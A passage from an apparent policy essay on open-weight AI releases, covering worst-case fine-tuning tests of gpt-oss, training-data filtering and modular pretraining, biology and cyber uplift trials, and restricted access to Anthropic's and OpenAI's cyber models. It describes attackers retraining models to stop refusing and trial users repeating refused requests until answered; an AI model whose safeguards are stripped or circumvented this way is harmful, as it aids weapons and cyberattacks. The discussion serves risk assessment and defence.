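| The same model as a filtered paid service | 2 | 2 | No |
| An open-weight model that is already available | 3.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The first two rows don't account for any existing open-weight model. If there is one, attackers will use it, so the last row is the best estimate of what this release would change.

But risk can still build up over a series of such decisions. If the number of successes started at 1 and six releases each added 0.5, it would reach 4, even though every release would have passed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could therefore set one limit on the risk its own release adds and another on the total risk, which would apply however small its own contribution.

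The limits should also depend on how severe the harm is. If publishing the weights leads to an average of one more successful misuse every two years, the expected loss is $5,000 a year when each one is a $10,000 fraud. No plausible benefit would justify the same increase if each one caused an epidemic.

### Testing what attackers could make of the model

Developers often report the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives 88.9% for Beam, an American open-weight model with about 501 billion weights, counting answers that steer the user elsewhere as refusals. This figure is useful to a business that plans to run Beam unchanged, but it is little help in predicting what someone could do after retraining the model to stop refusing.

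Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure what an attacker could do by retraining it. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. They made private versions that almost never refused requests, and gave some extra training in biology or cybersecurity.

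They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

- **Biology.** The strongest version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.
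- **Cybersecurity.** Every version did worse than o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

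These tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate because they assume that the safeguards will fail. They may overstate the marginal risk, since Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, not its open-weight competitors. But they admit that they had little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Methods will also improve. Someone in 2028 will be able to apply that year's techniques to weights from 2025, so a developer needs to leave a margin between its worst-case result and the level it considers dangerous.

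### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards might survive publication if the model never learned the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Stella Biderman and others tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and AISI. They filtered the data before training, using safer stand-ins for the most dangerous biological information.

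The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights each, still lacked the dangerous knowledge even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text. Fortune (2025) reported that the filtering did not noticeably harm their general performance. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

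OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can learn a lot from the half that remains. A developer that claims to have filtered its data should therefore show that the finished model lacks the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove.

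Filtering also produces a single model with fixed abilities. Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument, since a developer that wanted to give a vetted laboratory advanced virology abilities would have to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids this limitation, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

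For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology texts, for example, most of the learning goes into the virology modules, and the general weights change less often or not at all. When it trains on ordinary text, the training program occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules, which removes most of what the model learned about virology.

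Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. One training run produced versions that performed about as well as five separately filtered models. When the researchers tried to restore the deleted knowledge through further training, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while a model that had learned everything and then been trained to "forget" recovered nearly all of it. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels for sensitivity.

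A steward could use such a method to keep the complete model for vetted users and publish a reduced version. But the work is at an early stage. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 560 times as many. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in the models it sells.

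Both approaches probably suit biology better than cyberattacks. Virology is a small and fairly separate part of what a model learns, whereas hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. When gpt-oss failed at cyber tasks, it was mostly because it managed its time poorly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Developers will want to fix all of those weaknesses for their ordinary customers, and doing so will also make the model better at hacking.

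### How much models help novices with biology

Tests measure what a model knows, but an attacker also has to apply that knowledge in a laboratory. The largest public trial in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

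Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out AI more than doubling the chance of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

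*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work done at a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Most participants also had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

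The need for practical skills that nobody can learn from text seems to explain only part of the gap. The original analysis of the laboratory trial treated 56 people in the AI group as having passed the planning stage of one task, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), used the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. On that count, 41% succeeded.

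The models had often given the others bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, their finding makes it risky to assume that today's models would help as little as those of mid-2025 did.

Concentrating on complete beginners may also be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

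Neither trial measured the marginal risk of a particular release, because both compared AI with the internet alone. If a good open-weight model is already available, the developer needs to know how much better people do with the new one. Researchers could measure this by giving one group the new model and the other the existing one.

Researchers can also get a clearer answer by deciding in advance what would count as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts wrote attack plans with a model or with public tools alone, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which tools each writer had used. The model made a confirmed, material difference only for radiological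 weapons. But a better plan may still fail in practice, as the laboratory trial shows.

Trials like these are too slow to run before every release. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running them about every six months and using the results to check quicker tests. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Preparing early matters even more for open weights, because a company can later add a filter to its own service but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

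### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

The companies that signed Microsoft's July letter argued that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, partly because it helps defenders. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, support competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely that they help attackers more.

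The signatories' argument is strongest for cyberattacks. A company can use a model to search its own software for flaws, fix them and send the fixes to millions of machines within weeks. Open weights let small firms and volunteers do this too, without asking anyone's permission. But attackers get the model on the same day and can use it immediately, while defenders still have to write and distribute fixes. The argument therefore supports publishing a model after defenders have had a head start more than publishing it at once.

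It is less clear how much models help inexperienced hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people. Participants attempted three attacks from start to finish, and half of the participants used 2025 models. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills.

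Half the people who had AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. So the safeguards slowed people down but did not reliably stop them. If the weights were open and the refusals removed, people would not face even that delay.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than attacks on software, because nobody can update human bodies the way a company updates a program. Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccine development. A model might help design a vaccine in a day, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people.

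The letter doesn't answer this, since its examples of defence come from cybersecurity. However, the speed of defence matters only if models can really help someone make such a weapon, and the evidence on whether they help novices is still mixed. Defenders can also act earlier, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA check customers' orders. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that such measures may be more effective than restricting information. But these measures don't require published weights, so they do little to support the claim that openness helps defenders in biology.

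### What the power to cut people off achieves

A company that keeps its model's weights private can ban a user it catches planning an attack. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, argues that this power is overrated because it is part of a company's contract with its customers and applies to nobody else. He thinks the people Amodei fears were never customers. About two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and most of the companies publishing the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

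Banning a skilled hacker who already uses a downloaded model takes away only the closed model's advantage over the best open one. For cyberattacks, that advantage was still large when Kimi K3 came out in July. Revoking access is therefore most useful while a company's lead lasts, and does very little afterwards.

His claim that attackers aren't customers is weaker for biology. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that ChatGPT users had asked how to make and spread biological weapons. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, OpenAI suspended the accounts. So at least some people who ask such questions use ordinary commercial services, where a company can notice them.

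But the same report weakens the case for closed models. ChatGPT had answered some of the questions in enough detail to alarm the experts who reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI did not report the users to US law enforcement. Suspending an account does not take back the answers, and the user can open another account or switch to an open model. Cutting a user off prevents harm only if the company notices in time and the user has no good alternative.

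Keeping the weights private also lets a company fix faulty safeguards for every user at once, an advantage that Krikorian does not discuss. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one.

### What Anthropic asked for

In his July 2026 statement, Amodei did not call for restricting open weights as such. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Amodei also opposed stopping US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. This resembles Krikorian's argument that rules for honest users do not bind anyone else.

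He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- Governments should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, covering cyberattacks, biology and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

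He supported proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought testing should be used to find out whether open models are more dangerous, without assuming beforehand that they are. He also thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

The statement leaves out how safe a model must be to pass and what happens if it fails, which people need to know before they support or oppose mandatory testing. Suppose a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous ability. If the tests take filters and monitoring into account, the closed model might pass, while the open one fails because users can remove its safeguards. Such a rule would apply the same standard to both models and still prevent publication of the strongest open weights. If the tests measured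 only the underlying ability, the closed model would fail too.

David Sacks and others have also accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have large amounts of computing power. It also points to self-interest among the signatories, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small developers. These commercial motives are good reasons to have someone other than a competitor run the tests, but they don't show which side is right about biology.

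### Weighing the benefits when nobody can undo the release

Publishing weights has benefits that a paid service can't fully match. Kapoor and colleagues give several. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Users can also adapt a model to a neglected language or decide for themselves what it should discuss.

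The benefits of a release also need to be compared with what existing models offer. A developer that calls the added risk small because a similar open model exists has to accept that the release may also add little for users. The new model could still offer something new, such as lower running costs. Reflection AI says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models. That would help a small business, but it would also let an attacker make three or four times as many attempts for the same money.

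Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Those unknown dangers matter more when a decision is permanent. A company that finds a new danger in its paid service can limit the damage by switching the model off, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published, so it would need to find the danger before release.

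Waiting can be worthwhile even when a release looks beneficial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a dangerous ability, and that publishing a model with this ability would cause a net harm of 30 units. If the ability exists, three more months of testing would have a 50% chance of finding it, so waiting prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 units of harm. If users lose only 1 unit of benefit from the delay, the developer should wait. If the possible harm were 10 units, waiting would prevent only an expected 0.5 units, and the developer should publish now. Waiting would also be less useful if a competitor were about to publish an equally capable model.

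A developer can give users most of a model's benefits before publishing its weights by offering it as a paid service, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Meanwhile, outside testers try to make the private weights as dangerous as possible. A few months without serious misuse of the paid service would not be enough to justify publication, because its users would have faced filters and the risk of a ban.

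Before testing starts, the developer should write down which results would stop the release and give the list to someone outside the company. Otherwise it will set its limits after months of work, with customers waiting, and will find it easy to decide that whatever the tests found is acceptable. An overseer should be especially suspicious if the developer measured risks against the best existing open model but benefits against having no open model.

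## Choosing who may use a restricted model

A developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights private can still let outsiders use the model, but it has to choose which ones. Those chosen to use a model like Mythos Preview get a head start on repairing their software. In 2026 Anthropic started by inviting organisations, while OpenAI let individuals and companies apply.

### How Project Glasswing grew

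Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access, but the announcement doesn't name them. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Many of the partners had received the model several weeks before the launch.

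On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, as well as suppliers whose code many others rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

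A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passes risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. An Anthropic manager told Axios that Fable 5 was deliberately cautious at launch, so it would also turn away some legitimate security work (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). After June, being left out of Glasswing therefore mattered less to ordinary customers, but it still mattered to small security firms whose daily work looks like hacking.

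Anthropic then gradually moved from inviting users to accepting applications. In August it offered Mythos 5 through other security companies' products and expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). Since 6 October the programme has had three levels of access, and Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access level. Customers on any paid plan can apply (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026)).

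### What Anthropic disclosed about its choices

In April, Anthropic described the 40 or so unnamed organisations only as ones that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. In June it gave more detail, saying that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic and estimating that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

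These are sensible grounds, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. The project page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists only the launch partners. The announcements don't set out the security requirements, how Anthropic compared candidates, or how anyone could challenge a refusal.

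Suppose a water company with three million customers asked Anthropic for access to a restricted model and heard nothing. Anthropic might have rejected it as too small, doubted its security or never considered it. Size might be a good reason, since the maker of control software used by hundreds of water companies should probably come first. But without an explanation, the water company would not know whether to improve its security, ask its supplier to apply or give up.

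Anthropic has some justification for secrecy about the members. A full list would tell attackers whose staff and contractors to target, and outsiders have used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview. The project's findings are also worth stealing. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that his first reaction to the project was "Wow, that's a big target" (*Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026)). But Anthropic could protect its members and still publish its selection rules, or show the full list to an outside reviewer in confidence.

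The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical systems, was reportedly not among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* attributes this to Axios and also relays a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. The NSA defends government networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons to keep some software flaws secret. If the reports are right, an agency that may want to exploit flaws got the model before the agency whose main job is to help others fix them.

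Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. When a company doesn't publish its rules for access, applicants have to learn what it wants through personal contacts. Large technology companies have those contacts, but a regional hospital group probably doesn't.

### What the search for flaws produced

Glasswing partners searched their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The report does not give the total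 number of flaws the partners had fixed.

Anthropic publishes much more about open-source software. Its public dashboard shows how many flaws have reached each stage (Anthropic, 2026). It also keeps a public ledger that lists each flaw as a coded fingerprint until Anthropic can safely reveal the details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has repeatedly checked the ledger against Anthropic's claims, most recently on 9 November (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)).

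| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Fixed, according to VulnCheck's count of the ledger | 217 |

The ledger lists 0.6% of the 37,966 possible flaws as fixed. That percentage makes the project look worse than it is, because some of those flaws will turn out not to be real, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the reported flaws, VulnCheck counts 4% as fixed and Anthropic counts 12%.

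The dashboard and the ledger nearly match on how many flaws were reported, but not on how many were fixed. Anthropic says maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the ledger may be slow to record such fixes. But the gap is growing. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger showed 217 and the dashboard 629. Until Anthropic explains the gap, an overseer should treat the dashboard's figure as the company's claim and the ledger's as the number of fixes with a public record.

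Many reports were also too recent to have been fixed. The ledger gained 4,613 entries between Garrity's last two counts, and the software industry normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing a flaw. But Anthropic had already reported about 2,300 flaws by September. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that older group, only about a quarter of the group would be fixed, so recent reports explain just part of the shortfall.

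### Why fixes lag behind

A model can search thousands of files in a day, but a person still has to confirm each flaw, write to the maintainer and agree on a repair. Anthropic said in October that its capacity to check findings was limiting its work. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have the same problem. By May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, although a serious flaw took only two weeks to fix on average.

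The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not security flaws, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The share of real flaws was much lower than on the dashboard, where outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). The rate also covers only findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but the ledger has a similar problem on a larger scale, with 1,654 of its 7,349 entries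 marked as duplicates.

Claude also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who receives 20 "critical" reports therefore still has to work out which ones are urgent.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold technical details that attackers could use before a fix is ready. But each partner could report how many serious flaws it had found and fixed without revealing any of them, and the public would then know whether the companies Anthropic chose had used their head start well.

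These results should affect who gets a restricted model next. Companies can repair their own code fairly quickly. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An open-source project with two volunteers may need paid help with repairs more than it needs another list of flaws. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations in April and set up a $35 million fund in August, but the fund provides Claude usage rather than money. That can help volunteers write a fix, though they still need time to check it. Since October, maintainers have been able to request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Garrity criticises this for moving work from Anthropic to the people it had promised to help.

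### How OpenAI lets people apply

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a few organisations got models that refuse fewer security requests. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear, objective criteria, on the grounds that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

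By May it had three levels of access, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI had trained the most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. The vetting therefore determined what help people could get from a model of similar ability. The programme is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI describes its levels as follows.

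| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All customers | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals from the strongest general models, for work such as authorised test attacks |

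An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

This is much more open than Glasswing was in April, because a researcher without contacts at OpenAI can at least apply. But individuals can't apply for Red, and Blue currently gets them fewer refusals only from a weaker model. The strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its usual safeguards under Blue, though OpenAI says it is working on changing this for Astra models.

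Applicants also have few rights if something goes wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check but not getting access, though a colleague on the same team had. Support staff replied that they could not explain or override the result, and that the process "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher had joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program immediately.

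One forum complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the official rules are similar. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, some applicants can now try again, but support staff still can't overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits there that its technical error removed some people's Blue access. It apologised and asked them to reapply, without promising to restore their access. Organisations have little more security, because OpenAI's contract lets it suspend or end their access "in its sole discretion".

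An automatic identity check can apply the same rule to everyone and still be unfair to someone whose documents it misreads. Anthropic's early invitations relied more on judgement, which can account for unusual cases but is more open to favouritism. Both methods need a person who can review disputed cases.

### Whether a company should decide

Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published the week after the launch, accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first. If Anthropic overlooked a flaw in hospital software, the patients harmed would have had no say in its priorities.

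As long as access is limited, though, someone has to choose who gets it. Releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders, and withholding it entirely would have left the flaws in place until someone found them with another company's model. Anthropic had the model and could act immediately. This is a good defence of an emergency decision in April, but a weaker defence of a permanent arrangement. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually be best suited to run this kind of work, but six months later it moved the partners into a programme of its own.

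Selected companies may also gain an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a rival without the model might lose customers to them. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. There is no evidence that this influenced the choice, and almost anyone drawing up such a list would include them because so many people depend on their software. But a smaller cloud company that Anthropic turned down might still suspect favouritism and would have no way to find out whether it was right.

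Companies with the most users will inevitably gain some advantage if they get access first. Anthropic could limit this advantage by requiring partners to share what they learn about software that their competitors also use. In May it began allowing partners to pass findings to regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, but this does not require them to share.

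Schneier on Security also argues that fifty companies cannot replace the whole research community. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux. They are likely to do worse on medical devices, factory controls and the software of regional banks, where a specialist would have to guide them. An attacker with the right expertise could guide them too, so excluding specialists may leave these systems the least protected.

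But every extra user makes a leak more likely, and Schneier on Security agrees that it was sensible to let the largest software makers patch first. The June expansion helped by adding suppliers to hospitals and utilities, though it still gave access to organisations and not to independent experts. A steward could let specialists work on the steward's own computers, one device or system at a time, and record what they do. It would then not need to trust them as much as partners who use the model freely.

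Researchers without access may have missed less than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the announcement's examples with smaller public models, and Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Its advantage was much clearer in exploiting them. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. If public models can find many of the same flaws, defenders can start work without access to Mythos Preview, and the case for restricting it rests mainly on how it could help attackers.

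The list makes other countries dependent on a foreign company. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points out that officials in allied capitals looked through the April announcement and found only American partners. He expects access to the best models to become scarcer as companies worry about misuse and distillation, run short of computing power and face more US government involvement. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries that could lose access at any time may turn to Chinese AI.

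People in those countries benefit when an American company fixes software they also use, such as Firefox, but this doesn't help with software used only in Kenya, for example. Adding members from more than 15 countries in June did not end the dependence. Later that month, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its new models altogether. Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would lose its power supply, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against cutting off allies.

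The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests clients' security, told IT Brew that it was "a chance for us to get ahead". In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have a comparable model within six to twelve months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the first partners had four to five months to prepare, but the organisations added in June had only two or three. Mozilla's repairs show that a head start can be useful, although much can remain unfixed when it ends, as the open-source figures show.

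Restricting access and paying for repairs work best together, though the Stimson Center worries that governments and companies will spend money on controlling access when they should spend it on repairs. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview.

### What fair selection would require

A company can choose users both quickly and fairly in an emergency. The table compares Glasswing, as it ran before October, with OpenAI's programme on five requirements.

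| Requirement | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly: general aims, but no vetting rules | Partly: account requirements and general factors, but not how OpenAI weighs them |
| Reasons for a refusal | None promised | No: support staff can't give details of the checks |
| Appeal | None announced | No, though some applicants can try again |
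| Conflict-of-interest rules | None announced | None in the published programme terms |
| End date | No date; Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first | No date; OpenAI expects access to broaden over time |

Anthropic's current programme does better on the first requirement, because it explains who can join and how to apply.

Published criteria should include how many people depend on the applicant's software, whether the applicant can keep the model secure, and whether it has the staff to fix the flaws it finds. The staffing criterion would have been especially useful in Glasswing. The criteria also need an order of priority, since a small maker of heart monitors may be more important than a large maker of games.

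The **reasons** given for a refusal can be short. The company could tell an applicant that its security was inadequate without revealing how the company detects impostors. A legitimate applicant could then fix the problem, and a pattern of similar refusals might reveal a mistake in the rules.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and it has to be fast. If a head start lasts five months, a three-month appeal would use up most of it. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit, with a quicker decision for hospitals and other emergency services. People who lose access through the company's error should get it back without competing for it again.

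Conflict-of-interest rules should cover applicants that invest in the developer, supply it or compete with it. Staff who manage those relationships should not decide on access, and the developer should publish how many admitted organisations have such ties.

An end date prevents an emergency restriction from becoming permanent by default. The restriction could expire after six months unless the company publishes a reason to renew it. It could be reviewed sooner if an open-weight model gains the same ability, because the restriction would then mostly hold back defenders.

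An overseer can test how well the rules work by comparing a sample of refused applicants with accepted ones. If investors and large customers get in with weaker cases than the hospitals and volunteers who were refused, the company is using a safety restriction to favour its business partners. The overseer should also check how many members have fixed the flaws they found, because an organisation that has had the model for months without fixing any is holding a place that another applicant could use.

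## Sharing the gains

Most people will never apply for a restricted model, so a steward that builds AI on the public's behalf needs other ways to benefit them. It can let people use its ordinary models, give away some of its money, or let outsiders decide where that money goes. A company can do one of these without doing the others. Its free chatbot may help a student in Lagos with her homework without giving her a share of the profits, and it can donate to a hospital without giving the patients a say in whether the money should go to a school instead.

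*Democratising AI* (2023) gives several reasons for sharing money as well as access. The money could support people who lose their jobs to automation, and keep poorer countries from falling further behind. Companies may also owe it, because they train their models on work that people have produced over centuries.

### Who gets to use the models

OpenAI offers ChatGPT free so that everyone can take part in the opportunities AI creates. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) reports that as many women as men use its tools and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, and says this mirrors the global workforce. The income figure is weak evidence of that, because the great majority of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000. The agenda doesn't give the actual percentage, but if 60% of ChatGPT's users earned less than that, its users as a group would still be much richer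 than the global workforce.

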